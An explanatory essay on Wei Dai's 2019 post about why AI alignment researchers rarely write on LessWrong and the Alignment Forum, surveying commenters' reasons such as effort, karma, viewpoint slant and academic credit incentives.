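# Wei Dai's "Disincentives for participating on LW/AF": why alignment researchers avoid public forums, and what might change that

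## What did Wei Dai think was keeping researchers off the forums?

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* is a short post by Wei Dai about why so few AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, wrote on the two public forums open to them. "LW" is LessWrong, a forum for discussing reasoning and AI. "AF" is the Alignment Forum, which shares LessWrong's software and content but only lets approved members post. In LessWrong's archive, the post is dated 10 May 2019 and has 45 comments.

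Wei Dai is a computer engineer who wrote the Crypto++ cryptography library and in 1998 proposed b-money, a design for digital cash that the Bitcoin white paper later cited. By 2019 he was working on alignment as an "independent researcher". He admitted that July, in *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019), that this mostly meant commenting on other people's posts. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* traces the habit from the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1994, through the Extropians, everything-list and SL4 lists, to LessWrong, where he has posted since 2009.

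### Two forums on one platform

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), started LessWrong in 2009. The team that later rebuilt the site also built the Alignment Forum, which replaced an older forum that MIRI had run for two years. After two months of public testing, the team's lead developer, Oliver Habryka, officially opened the new forum on 29 October 2018 with *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018). According to LessWrong's launch FAQ, the Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members, from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind and from their collaborators, and its membership would grow "rarely and slowly".

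The software automatically copied every Alignment Forum post and comment to LessWrong, but a LessWrong post or comment reached the Alignment Forum only if a member or moderator promoted it. Non-members could therefore read everything and comment on the LessWrong copy of any Alignment Forum post, but could not write on the Alignment Forum directly.

Outsiders whose work was promoted could answer members' comments on it, begin to earn karma on the Alignment Forum, and vote there. (Karma is the score that a post, comment or user gets from other users' votes.) Someone whose work members often promoted and upvoted automatically became a candidate for the moderators to consider, and anyone could fill in a short application form. Finding the way in took some persistence. In May 2019, Wei Dai noticed that a newcomer who tried to comment on the Alignment Forum got a message to log in or go to LessWrong,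 with no link to the same post there.

Only members could write on the Alignment Forum, but everything they posted there also appeared on LessWrong, where the whole readership could comment and vote on it. LessWrong displayed two karma scores for this content, one combining votes from both sites and one from Alignment Forum voters alone. In its general FAQ, published in June 2019, LessWrong asked users to upvote what they wanted to see more of and downvote what they wanted less of, and explained that votes from users with more karma counted for more.

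The designers had some reason to think the link with LessWrong was harmless. They asked people invited to the test version whether the link would make them contribute more or less, on a scale from 0 to 6 where 3 meant that it did not matter. LessWrong reported that 34 people answered, with a mean of 3.7 and a median of 3, and only one person chose a number below 3. But people who answer a survey about a new forum are probably more inclined to use it than the colleagues Wei Dai was worried about.

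### The retreat

Wei Dai had recently attended a research retreat with many alignment researchers, the "vast majority" of whom either did not post or comment on the two forums at all or did so much less than he would have liked. He gave no count and did not name the retreat, so this is one person's impression of one gathering. It is also compatible with a growing forum. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!*, written shortly before the site's third birthday, several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

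Wei Dai did not get a chance to ask these researchers why they stayed away, because there were other things to talk about. He said he was speculating from his own experience and "folk psychology", and he suggested that the LessWrong team run a survey to get a better picture. He did not try to explain why some researchers didn't read the forums much, since he had even less idea about that.

Wei Dai's list of disincentives, meaning things that make a person less willing to post or comment, was partly a guess about people unlike himself. In *Forum participation as a research strategy* he described commenting as closer to play than to work, and allowed that he might be "an extreme outlier" in finding it so easy. Four months before the retreat post, in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* (2019), he wrote that he much preferred to comment in public and had trouble understanding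 people who preferred to do it in private. Private documents made him anxious because he feared that after a weak comment he wouldn't be invited to the next draft.

### What he listed

Wei Dai's list includes downvotes and criticism that feels too harsh or is otherwise unpleasant. LessWrong's staff had already noticed a problem with downvotes. A few weeks earlier they had introduced notifications of changes in users' karma, and Habryka (2019), in *Hiding negative karma notifications by default*, reported that one slightly negative day tended to outweigh many strongly positive ones. On 4 May, six days before Wei Dai's post, the site began hiding the negative changes unless a user asked to see them.

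The comments under that announcement show how differently people react to downvotes. One commenter found them interesting and didn't feel punished by them, but knew several respected people who still reacted negatively after years on the site. Another described a LessWrong user who had taken a drop in the score of one of his comments as pointed feedback. The commenter was fairly sure they had caused the drop themselves by changing a strong upvote to an ordinary one, for minor reasons. Authors who aren't told why a score fell may assume a worse reason than the real one.

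Wei Dai also listed the lack of a response as a disincentive. An author may get fewer upvotes than the work seems to deserve, or little engagement, or may feel ignored when the other person in an exchange stops replying. He had firmer evidence for this than intuition. In January he had noticed that drafts of AI safety articles shared privately as Google Docs often attracted ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Typo corrections explained part of the difference, but he said much of it was real discussion. A researcher who has seen both kinds of response has good reason to expect less from the public one. Wei Dai had long been interested in abandoned exchanges. Timelines Wiki lists a 2009 post called "Agree, Retort, or Ignore?" and another, from 2012, on reasons why someone might "ignore" you.

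Wei Dai also thought that public debate was more adversarial, or zero-sum, than private talk, so people who wanted to think together would choose to do it in private. Votes make this worse, because when two people disagree in a comment thread, the one with fewer upvotes can feel that he has lost, whatever the merits of what he wrote.

A commenter on the Google Docs question offered an explanation unrelated to votes, which is that conversations settle near the most collaborative style for which every pair of participants has enough trust. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of five has 10 and a forum of a hundred has 4,950. If one distrustful pair is enough to put people on their guard, a large forum will almost always have one. This is also a conjecture, and real threads seldom involve everyone on the forum, but it would explain why courteous people still write more defensively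 for a large audience.

Writing a comment also takes more effort than saying the same thing in conversation, and the reply may come hours or days later, after the train of thought is lost. A writer has to anticipate misunderstandings that a speaker could notice and correct right away. One person who answered the Google Docs question estimated, from their own habits, that polishing a comment for the public took three to five times as long, and said that this often removed the motivation to comment at all.

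The last disincentive, which Wei Dai added after publishing the post, is that a public comment may leave a record of its author being wrong. This could worry a professional. In the same January discussion, one author who circulated drafts privately wanted embarrassing mistakes to be found there, rather than in public, where internet archives or screenshots could preserve them. Fear of a permanent record also makes commenting more work, since a remark that may be held against its author in five years needs more checking than one a colleague will soon forget.

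Wei Dai had five suggestions. LessWrong could let two people hold a discussion in real time and post it as one unit, with votes going equally to both. It could also disable downvotes on the Alignment Forum and show authors more clearly what good their posts did, perhaps by counting readers. He repeated one of his earlier feature requests, which was meant to help with the feeling of being ignored. He also asked users to be less critical of newcomers and engage with them more positively. He closed on a tangent, asking whether the site was preparing for AI systems that people could hire to sway opinion on forums.

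### Why one cost does not suit everyone

Wei Dai's only real argument in the post, which comes between the list and the suggestions, is that any forum unpleasant enough to stop a thick-skinned person from posting bad work will necessarily keep out some good work by people who are easily discouraged. Disincentives do some good because they discourage people from posting poor material, but people differ in how strongly they feel them.

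As an example with invented numbers, suppose a forum places the same burden on everyone, and a person leaves when that burden multiplied by their sensitivity to it exceeds the benefit they expect from posting. Good authors expect a benefit of 10 and weak authors a benefit of 4. Each group includes some people with a sensitivity of 1 and others with a sensitivity of 3. Dividing benefit by sensitivity gives the burden above which each kind of author leaves.

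| Author | Expected benefit | Sensitivity | Leaves when the cost exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, thick-skinned | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Good, sensitive | 10 | 3 | 3.33 |
| Weak, thick-skinned | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Weak, sensitive | 4 | 3 | 1.33 |

No single level of disincentive keeps all the good authors and drives out all the weak ones. The thick-skinned weak authors leave only when it rises above 4, and by then the sensitive good authors, who leave above 3.33, have already gone. With 25 people of each kind, a disincentive of 3 leaves the forum with 50 good authors and 25 weak ones, while a disincentive of 4.5 leaves only 25 good authors. Which forum is better depends on how much harm the 25 weak authors do.

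Wei Dai's "necessarily" is too strong, though. If good authors expect a benefit of 15, the sensitive ones among them will stay until the disincentive passes 5, so a disincentive of 4.5 drives out every weak author and no good one. In general, some level of disincentive will separate the two groups whenever the ratio of the good authors' benefit to the weak authors' benefit is larger than the ratio of the highest sensitivity to the lowest. The benefit ratio was 2.5 in the first case and is 3.75 in this one, while the sensitivity ratio is 3 in both. Nobody has measured either ratio for LessWrong, but the arithmetic suggests that a forum can escape the dilemma by raising what good authors get out of posting as well as by reducing the disincentives they face. Wei Dai's idea of showing authors the good their posts do is a small step in that direction.

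The model treats each person's benefit as fixed, but in practice it depends on who else is there. Good authors may leave because of weak content, and this could be used to defend downvotes and blunt criticism. Suppose the 25 weak authors who remain at a cost of 3 make the forum tiresome enough to cut the good authors' benefit from 10 to 8. The sensitive good authors then leave at any cost above 2.67, so they leave the gentler forum too. It ends up with the same 25 good authors as the harsh one, plus the 25 weak ones.

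It also assumes that the disincentives on Wei Dai's list affect everyone equally, but they don't. When voters judge well, downvotes fall mostly on weak work, so they can deter weak authors more than good ones. The work of writing and the wait for a reply burden everyone, and probably careful people most. Member approval selects people for their past work, not for how much unpleasantness they can bear. The Alignment Forum already approved its members, which makes his proposal to drop downvotes there less risky than it would be on LessWrong. But because every Alignment Forum post also appeared on LessWrong, members would still have faced downvotes on the LessWrong copy unless LessWrong changed its rules too.

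## What reasons did researchers themselves give?

Rohin Shah gave the most detailed answer in a comment on *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*. He was then a PhD student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley and edited a newsletter on alignment research. Shah already posted a good deal, but he explained what discouraged him. His first reason, which was not on Wei Dai's list, was that the audience on the two forums mostly worked from a set of assumptions about AI safety that he didn't share. He thought this probably discouraged other safety researchers with a machine learning focus even more.

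### Viewpoint X

Shah first called these assumptions "the MIRI viewpoint". He then decided that the name was not quite right and switched to "viewpoint X", to make it clear that he had not defined it precisely. When Wei Dai asked for a clearer picture, Shah listed five features he associated with it:

- attention mainly to AI systems that are vastly more intelligent than people
- heavy reliance on utility functions, which give each possible outcome a number for how much an agent prefers it
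- "backwards-chaining", or starting from the goal, so that any idea needs a sequence of logical steps connecting it to a full solution to AI safety
- exact precision rather than robustness to errors, as if safety were a scientific problem and not an engineering one
- security mindset, a habit from computer security of assuming that any flaw in a system will eventually cause a failure

He disagreed most with the demand for precision and the focus on agents that maximise an explicit utility function, but he found the other three features reasonable in moderation.

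Wei Dai replied that many MIRI researchers seemed to have backed away from backwards-chaining, or never to have believed in it, and that this had been noticeable at the retreat. Shah had seen the same change in their writing. But they mostly didn't comment on the forums, and Shah couldn't see who upvoted what, so he didn't know whether the change had affected how forum users received other people's partial solutions.

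Wei Dai also asked whether Shah saw the slant in the votes, the posts or the replies, and Shah said he saw it in all three. His evidence on votes came from his own Value Learning sequence, a series of posts in three chapters about whether an AI system could learn what people want. The third chapter held the view he wanted to get across, and he had written the first two to help people with viewpoint X see why someone might hold that view. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the first two, as did some posts in the first chapter on misspecification, where a model of human behaviour rests on wrong assumptions.

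Long series tend to lose readers as they go on, which could explain the third chapter's low scores without any slant in the audience, but this explains the first chapter's low scores less well. Shah also looked at the last 20 or so posts on the Alignment Forum and judged that all of them, except newsletters and one retrospective, came from viewpoint X. He could hardly remember any comments that didn't. These are Shah's own classifications, based on a category he had declined to define, and nobody in the thread checked them.

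None of the five features strongly deterred Shah by itself. He was deterred more by "the lack of people close to my own viewpoint". This kind of disincentive can sustain itself. Suppose that 20 researchers with Shah's outlook would each post if at least six of the others did. If ten are already posting, the other ten have reason to join them. If only four are posting, each sees three others and stops. The two cases differ only in how many people were posting to begin with. Real people have different thresholds, and Shah planned to keep posting even if nobody engaged with his ideas in a way he found useful.

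His isolation also made criticism more burdensome. Shah thought a critical comment from someone who cared about precision and explicit utility functions was fairly likely to be useless to him, but he expected to feel obliged to answer it anyway. Wei Dai suggested that he not feel obliged. Shah agreed but said he found this hard in practice.

### Why a private chat was faster

Shah's second reason, which Wei Dai had also listed, was the effort of writing comments. During a public discussion about impact measures, which penalise an AI system for large side effects, Shah and Alex Turner (TurnTrout) had moved to private online messaging. Shah estimated that they reached a shared understanding about five times faster than they would have by exchanging long comments.

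Another commenter asked which part of the change had helped, and offered four possibilities. Shah mostly credited the quick replies. He said privacy and the chat format helped somewhat, and the absence of other people talking didn't help at all. Comments are expected to go into some depth and justify what they assert, he said, whereas in the chat he could state things without justification and only had to explain the ones he and Turner disagreed about. A public comment also has to defend points that two people already agree on, because other readers may not accept them.

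The fivefold figure is a guess about one conversation between two people who already knew the subject well. It estimates how quickly they came to understand each other and doesn't count what outsiders learned. Shah called the chat "uniquely bad" for bringing in new people and doubted that he would understand it himself two months later. He later posted a distillation, a short, clear account for people who hadn't been there, but the estimate doesn't include the time this took.

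The estimate from the Google Docs discussion, that polishing a comment took three to five times as long, is similar in size but concerns polish rather than delay. Lower expectations would help if polish is the main obstacle. But if Shah is right that delay matters most, a forum that welcomed rough comments could still be much slower than a chat.

### Karma as a teacher

One commenter gave several reasons for mostly staying out of discussions on the forums. The first was that karma interfered with their motivation and "research taste", the sense of which problems and approaches are worth pursuing. They didn't want to drift towards the average taste of LessWrong's users, which they didn't think was that great, and they believed alignment research needed more people who worked out their own direction and fewer who followed what was popular on LessWrong.

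Wei Dai had worried that downvotes hurt and that people felt they got too few upvotes. This objection applies even to an author who gets plenty of upvotes, because pleasant feedback can also change what a person chooses to work on. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people interested in how to do the most good, described something similar after hiding the karma scores on all comments there. The user could usually predict which comments would do well, so the scores added little information, but had sometimes hesitated to write because they expected downvotes. The expectation of downvotes can therefore stop a comment from being written, and the forum has no record of such comments.

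The same LessWrong commenter objected to how the site displayed Alignment Forum membership. They thought that the omega badges, separate karma and application process suggested to ordinary users that there were two classes of people, one of them "the officially approved experts", and that people can't easily stop themselves from tracking status. They also looked through the member list and found that it represented viewpoint X much better than it represented alignment research as a whole. They described the effect of downvotes on people's intuitive reactions as "herding elephants with small electric jolts", and they feared that cash prizes for answering questions could make the AI safety community less cooperative.

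The commenter said that the two classes of user were not their top reason for staying away. Their reading of the membership list agrees with Shah's impression but isn't fully independent of it, since they had read his comment and borrowed his label. A later discussion about admissions gives some support from the forum's side. In it, a leader of the forum's team told a researcher who had not met the bar that the team might have a "blindspot" around transparency work, which studies what goes on inside AI systems. One reason was that such work was easier to publish in existing computer science journals, so the moderators didn't see much of it. A membership list can become lopsided in this way without anyone intending to exclude a school of thought.

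### Polish and haste

People cited effort more than any other reason, and described it in more detail than Wei Dai had. The commenter who disliked karma said that comments took a lot of effort because they seemed to require very clear, reader-friendly writing, and that posts took far more. In this commenter's view, readers had got used to Eliezer Yudkowsky and to Scott Alexander, a popular blogger who had made his name on LessWrong, and judged posts by their standard rather than that of informal talk between researchers. Another commenter thought that LessWrong expected people to go on referring to posts forever, and that "it's hard to write for the ages", especially without knowing who the readers will be.

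A fairly active commenter explained why they seldom took the obvious option of writing quickly and accepting some mistakes. They said their quick comments would contain errors, sometimes serious ones, that a listener would excuse in a short conversation. They would also leave errors uncorrected and drop threads halfway through. Faster comments are worse, in their view, and because better people write better comments, readers would draw conclusions about the author.

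This last point makes the problem hard for one person to escape. As long as respected researchers don't often post rough comments, readers have some reason to take roughness as a bad sign about the author, so each researcher has a reason to polish or keep quiet. If respected researchers often posted rough comments, readers could infer little from roughness. Someone with a reputation to protect has more to lose from a careless paragraph than a stranger does, so the people whose rough thoughts would be most useful may be the most discouraged from posting them.

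### Criticism of something else

The first disincentive on Wei Dai's list was criticism that feels too harsh, but the commenters who discussed criticism mostly complained that it was beside the point. One said that feedback is unpleasant when it doesn't engage with what interests the author about the subject, and that the author has to respond anyway because bystanders might otherwise assume there is no good answer. Another compared it to trying to discuss how a shade of green affects the look of an object with someone who insists that green doesn't exist.

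An author may also worry that replying to an attack on a claim they never made will look like an admission that they tacitly made it. Shah's sense of obligation reflects the same difficulty, but with a whole school of critics rather than one. In a private conversation, he could have said that the question didn't interest him and moved on, without an audience wondering why.

Later complaints suggest that this problem was widespread. In a LessWrong dispute about commenters who press authors with critical questions, one participant said this was the most common complaint they heard from authors about writing on the site. Authors objected partly because they felt obliged to answer. In *Killing Socrates*, Sabien criticised commenters who constantly find fault and leave authors to do the work of answering. An anonymous user who copied his essay to the Effective Altruism Forum had more or less stopped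 posting on both sites for the reasons he gave, after more than seven years and 2,500 karma on that forum, though this is only one person's experience.

### Nothing to gain, and somewhere else to talk

One commenter had a simpler hypothesis, that researchers stay away because "they don't anticipate any benefit". The commenter rarely posted on LessWrong because they preferred to talk in person with friends and high-status strangers. There they could control the conversation, and "internet randos" couldn't wander in and out of it. They thought the best way to attract good contributors was to have good contributors already, which is a more general form of Shah's difficulty.

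Another commenter, who was "basically thinking alone", wanted more discussion on the forum but wasn't surprised that people with access to research retreats didn't post much. By this reasoning, a forum is less useful to well-connected researchers because they have already discussed their ideas in person, so they may not post even if posting has few downsides.

Another user couldn't help checking for responses "rather obsessively" after posting, and sometimes kept quiet to avoid this. Wei Dai had listed the disappointment of getting too little response, but this user was bothered by the possibility of a response at any moment, so a more active forum might make things worse for them. They also felt that a comment had to be useful to be worth making, and often decided that their time would be better spent on a textbook.

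Contrary to the common complaint about effort, one person found that talking about a technical subject took more time and energy than writing about it, and most enjoyed sitting alone and writing up their thoughts clearly. They suggested that the forums were full of people like them, and that the researchers who stayed away didn't enjoy working this way. Another person found talking much easier but didn't entirely trust it, because a confused person can easily sound convincing in conversation, even to themselves.

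The discussion missing from the forums was happening in private, not on another public forum. Shah talked with people who shared or at least understood his views, many of them at CHAI, and wasn't sure that anything needed fixing. Others used private Google Docs. When someone asked about mailing lists, Wei Dai knew of only one, a private, low-traffic list run by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford. It included some outsiders, but most of the discussion was among the institute's own researchers. Wei Dai believed that many of the researchers at the retreat knew of the two forums and read at least some of the posts, and he guessed that they saw the forums as the main place for public discussion of alignment. If he was right, not knowing about the forums explains little of why they didn't take part.

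### How well did Wei Dai guess?

The replies most strongly support Wei Dai's points about effort, delay and the appeal of private conversation. They also give some support to his worry about leaving a record of being wrong. One commenter, discussing whether researchers could hire someone to write up their conversations, said anxiety about being misconstrued or turning out to be wrong was one of the main obstacles.

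Wei Dai had missed the reasons that concern who else is on the forum and what they reward, such as viewpoint X, karma's influence on research taste, and the badges. These were harder for him to see because he found commenting easy and enjoyable, and people comfortable with a forum's assumptions have little reason to notice them.

Nobody in the thread said much about feeling like the loser of a debate when the other person got more upvotes, or about feeling ignored when someone stopped replying. The active commenter who avoided hasty remarks worried instead about being the one to drop the conversation. Nobody said they stayed away because they got too few upvotes either, but one respondent to a light-hearted questionnaire for LessWrong users, summarized in *Survey Results*, named this as the site's biggest problem: "My high-effort posts don't get enough upvotes." Others named the intimidating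 level of some AI posts and the lack of real-time tools for debate. The summary presents these answers as interesting examples, so they don't show how many people held each view.

### The people who could not answer

A reason's absence from the thread is weak evidence that it doesn't matter, because Wei Dai asked his question in the place that the missing researchers avoided. Everyone who replied had found commenting worth the trouble at least once. The active commenter noted that the post was probably aimed at people who commented less. Many of those who replied didn't say whether they did alignment research.

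This selection distorts some reasons more than others. A person who dreads harsh public criticism is unlikely to say so in a public comment, so the thread probably understates that fear. People who find writing easy are more likely to reply, so if even they complain about the effort, the researchers who stayed silent may well find it worse.

Only a small share of LessWrong's readers comment. According to an answer to *Does someone have a guesstimate of the ratio of lurkers to posters*, a later question on the site, about 40,000 logged-out users and 4,000 logged-in users visited in a typical week, and around 400 people commented. That is roughly 100 silent readers for each commenter, or about 20 counting only people who visit more regularly.

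Commenters and silent readers may also have different complaints. LessWrong's 2016 community survey, from before the site's relaunch, drew about 3,000 responses. One user who explored the data found that people who had both read and commented were less likely than others to complain about the site's focus on AI, relative to how much they complained overall, and more likely to complain about jargon and overly high standards. The user ran no statistical tests, and most respondents were not alignment researchers. If the same difference held in 2019, the thread would have overrepresented complaints about high standards and underrepresented complaints about the forums' subject matter.

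Surveys can reach people who never comment. Of the 558 people who answered LessWrong's 2023 census, about 42% said they had never posted or commented. But the surveys closest to Wei Dai's question are small. A group designing AI tools for alignment researchers announced one in March 2022 and received 22 responses. About half of the respondents named the Alignment Forum as their main platform for communicating research, and talking to others was the most common source of their insights. This fits the view that researchers value conversation highly, but it can't show that conversation keeps them off the forums, since many of the same people used both. The group had also advertised the survey in a forum post, which would tend to attract forum readers.

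Pinsent (2024), in *This is why people are reluctant to write on the EA Forum*, asked about reluctance directly and received 20 responses in four days through an online form, all of which gave a reason. Pinsent counted "too time-consuming" separately from "lack of time", because the first suggests that the forum's standards are high and the second only that the person is busy. The replies to Wei Dai often don't distinguish between the two, although a forum can do something about the first and very little about the second. One of Pinsent's respondents blamed groupthink on the rule that gives users with more karma stronger votes, and said that without it they would read and write there "often and happily, instead of seldom and begrudgingly".

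A form is easier to answer than a public thread, and it spares people the audience some of them fear. But Pinsent recruited through the Effective Altruism Forum, so he too could only reach people who still read it, and his respondents were not specifically alignment researchers. Under his original question, *Why are you reluctant to write on the EA Forum*, one reply suggested stressing the benefits of posting could be at least as effective as reducing the drawbacks. That agrees with the commenter who thought the missing researchers saw no benefit, but neither commenter had asked the researchers from the retreat.

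## What does a researcher gain by posting?

In 2017, Wei Dai argued that online forums help a whole field sort good work from bad. In July 2019, less than three months after his post on why researchers avoid public forums, he argued that commenting makes an individual a better researcher. The first claim can be true without the second, because discussion that benefits a field may burden the people who contribute more than it helps them.

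### Sorting work after it appears

The 2017 argument came out of a dispute about peer review, the practice of having a few experts judge a paper before a journal or conference publishes it. Defenders of peer review said that without it, cranks and people repeating refuted ideas would overwhelm researchers. Wei Dai replied that such work was easy to spot on a forum. On LessWrong, he judged articles in his own specialty himself and used votes and other people's comments to decide which of the rest deserved his attention.

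He thought this had two advantages over peer review. Every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in the field, so only one of them has to recognise a promising piece and point it out to the others. Critics also write in public, so careless comments damage their reputations.

The first advantage depends on how many specialists are reading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 5% chance of reading a good post and speaking up for it. With 50 specialists, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. With five, it is about 23%. A large audience helps bad work too. If each of the 50 has a 1% chance of wrongly praising a bad post, about 40% of bad posts will be praised by at least one specialist, and other experts will have to spend time correcting the mistake.

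One commenter replied that spotting cranks takes so much effort that academics had given up on it, and said they had given up on it on LessWrong too. Someone suggested that a busy academic could read only posts with many upvotes or praise from trusted people. That would save the academic time, but other people would still have to read the unsorted posts first.

Another commenter had published an article in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The journal had made them look for flaws systematically and write a couple of pages each. If the commenter had just posted the article somewhere, they might have ignored it. A forum relies on readers' curiosity, which often leads them to interesting work but doesn't ensure that anyone checks a long proof.

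The second advantage also has a cost, because the risk to reputation that restrains careless critics discourages careful ones too.

### Status as a motive

A commenter on the 2017 post doubted that people solve problems together just for fun. The commenter admitted to coming up with smart things to say only in return for status, and found it very discouraging to post something and get no response. They assumed Wei Dai was different, because he had come up with updateless decision theory on his own. In that theory of rational choice, an agent follows the plan that looked best before it made any observations.

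Wei Dai corrected them, saying that status was "a significant motivation even for me". He said the theory would probably not exist without forums like Extropians, everything-list and LessWrong, which gave him motivation and feedback. The feedback may have come from very few people, though. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge* (2025), he recalled that Hal Finney, a cryptographer, was the only person who seriously tried to understand an early version.

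Someone in the same exchange argued that removing obstacles would not be enough to attract researchers, and that a forum also had to create a new source of status. Most of Wei Dai's 2019 suggestions were about removing obstacles.

### Commenting as research

In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, published on 30 July 2019, Wei Dai set aside his embarrassment about working mainly through comments, since his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums. He claimed six benefits for the habit:

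- It takes little willpower, although writing full posts takes more, and he sometimes wrote comments when he should perhaps have written posts.
- Reading a post in order to comment on it exposes gaps in the reader's knowledge, and the wish not to look stupid is a reason to fill them.
- It helps a researcher keep up with other people's work. A contest on "counterfactual oracles", question-answering AI systems designed to have no incentive to manipulate their readers, led him to catch up on research he had not been following.
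- An argument made in reply to one post may apply more widely and grow into a post of its own.
- Following many lines of research at once produces new combinations of ideas. He gave updateless decision theory as an example, along with the idea of "human safety problems", which applies the concerns of AI safety to people.
- It teaches a researcher what colleagues know and believe, which makes it easier to explain new ideas to them.

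Wei Dai suspected that he was unusual in finding comments easy to write, but thought they might become easy for most people with practice. One commenter had the same experience and expected that most people would too. However, effort was the most common complaint in the replies to the retreat post, which suggests otherwise.

The other benefits depend less on temperament, but one commenter pointed out that researchers can also get most of them by talking to colleagues in an office. The commenter estimated that MIRI, OpenAI and the Future of Humanity Institute had about 30 to 150 researchers, roughly as many as were active on the two forums. A defender of forums replied that forums let a person follow many more lines of research, and that skipping a dull post is easier than walking away from a dull conversation. If both are right, forums help isolated researchers most.

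Some commenters said posting also attracts readers, a benefit missing from the list. One had met a man from the Czech Republic who said he had probably read more by the commenter than by William MacAskill, a well-known philosopher of effective altruism, because the commenter posted so often. This commenter suspected that an online following brings more influence than an academic career, but fewer citations. Another commenter liked seeing a discussion affect other discussions within weeks.

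A newcomer asked how someone who mainly writes on forums can tell whether they are making progress. The answer was to look at karma and comments, while remembering that both may reflect groupthink, as may peer review. This feedback is of little use to anyone who already distrusts the judgment of the forum's users.

Wei Dai ended by suggesting that organisations give money, status or both to researchers who spend much of their time commenting. He knew of none that did. In the 2017 discussion, someone had proposed that a funder award grants based on a mailing list's discussions. Another participant had warned that online discussion probably works partly because no money depends on it, and that grants could make it political. Supporting a few people with a long record of good comments would carry less of this risk than paying for comments as they appear.

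### What argument cannot settle

The main objection to the 2019 post was that in many fields ideas are plentiful, and the valuable work is showing which ones are right. The commenter who raised it compared debating a city's population on a forum with taking a census. Likewise, researchers can argue about whether a change to a machine learning model would make it learn faster, or they can build the model and see.

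This commenter still thought that participating in forums was the better strategy for alignment, which in 2019 seemed to them to lack ideas more than papers. Wei Dai agreed that his advice did not suit every field, and added that people could comment a little more without making it their main way of working.

The commenter also complained that forum debates are long and winding, and that even when two researchers end up agreeing, the transcript is of little use to later readers. Wei Dai answered that people are free to distill a debate into a post or paper, a practice the forum's team later tried to encourage. He also said that most disagreements between traditional researchers are never resolved in public. The commenter replied that in computer science, new evidence usually settles a disagreement, and that this evidence can itself become a paper.

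A second commenter thought an idea that survived many critics was more trustworthy than one developed alone. The discussion then turned to why an experiment is more convincing when the researcher names a hypothesis beforehand. The first commenter proposed a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose there are 100 possible hypotheses, one of them true, and any result of an experiment fits ten of them. A researcher who sees the result and then picks one of the ten at random has a 10% chance of being right. If one hypothesis already had a 30% chance of being true based on earlier reasoning, a result that fits it raises that chance to about 82%.

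Forum debate could supply some of that earlier reasoning and so make experiments more informative, even when it can't replace them. But the first commenter thought that pure reasoning usually provides much less evidence than an experiment, and that an experiment provides much less than everything already known. On this view, forum participation is most useful for spreading existing knowledge and choosing what to test.

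### Who gets the credit

Career incentives are not among the six benefits. Wei Dai needed a salary or an academic reputation less than most researchers did. In *Trying to understand my own cognitive edge*, he recalled that "nonsensical peer review" of a conference paper had put him off academic research, and that a software product had earned him enough to stop paid work in his late twenties. He now thought much of his success came from being free of an employer's pressures and from looking hard for flaws in his own ideas, a habit he had learned in cryptography. He conceded that the status games of online forums probably distort thinking too. He also conceded that his way of working was terrible for gaining influence, since people had ignored his ideas for up to a decade or two.

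Wei Dai still gets ideas from exchanges with other commenters. In recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, he pointed one person to a post he had thought of after an earlier reply to them. He told another that their comment had made him realise that AI might speed up philosophy and strategy more than science, which has to wait for experimental results.

Few researchers have the same freedom, and academics depend on a kind of credit that forums don't provide. A commenter on the 2017 post called it "academic kudos" and distinguished it from fame. The commenter said that academics earn it by publishing in prestigious journals, and that even a best-selling popular book earns little of it.

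In 2023 David Krueger, an academic machine learning researcher, urged alignment researchers outside universities to publish in academic venues. He gave a stylised account of several conversations with them, in which they said that publishing was a lot of work and that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. When he pointed out that strangers might have useful expertise, they said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers and had no time to learn. Krueger concluded that funders should make their support conditional on "legible outputs", which is nearly the reverse of Wei Dai's suggestion that funders support people whose main output is comments.

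Krueger added, more cynically, that not publishing builds a moat around a researcher's work, because anyone interested has to talk to the researcher and more skilled competitors stay away. A commenter objected that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while many journals charge for access. The moat argument fits private Google Docs better than public posts. Another commenter thought that posting without publishing leaves researchers more exposed, because others can take their ideas and their work gets fewer citations.

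The main dispute was about how much publishing takes away from other work. One alignment researcher who drew on neuroscience said that aiming for machine learning conferences could cut some people's useful work by half or more. After two years in the field without peer-reviewed papers on alignment, this researcher was confident that far more neuroscientists knew about the work than if the same time had gone into writing papers. The researcher read other people's papers closely and wrote to the authors, some of whom said that hardly anyone else had read the paper in detail.

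Another commenter replied that few people are so proactive, and that early-career researchers with neither a PhD nor a formal record struggle to be taken seriously. They also argued that a researcher's own benefit is the wrong test, because most of the value of publishing goes to other people. The same is true of a good forum comment, so this argument supports rewarding both.

Someone who had shown LessWrong articles to machine learning researchers reported that some dismissed the articles because they had never heard of the author. Others said there was too little mathematics or code for them to judge the work. The same person harshly criticized academic publishing for its fees, delays and pressure to produce many small papers, but thought researchers who ignored it would lose jobs, funding and readers.

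These are individual accounts, and nobody in the discussion compared the careers of people who posted with those of people who published. But they show why a researcher might enjoy a forum, learn from it and still put a paper first. In *The misalignment of incentives in academic publishing and implications for journal reform*, Trueblood et al. (2025) make the related point that the success of new ways of publishing in general depends on how they affect the way academic credit is assigned.

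### A journal that pays its critics

In March 2026, Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a journal that would try to combine the speed of a forum with the credit of academic publication. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, they said it would prioritize work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but is unlikely to suit a machine learning conference. They saw reviewers' attention as the scarce resource and wanted reviewing to count towards a person's career.

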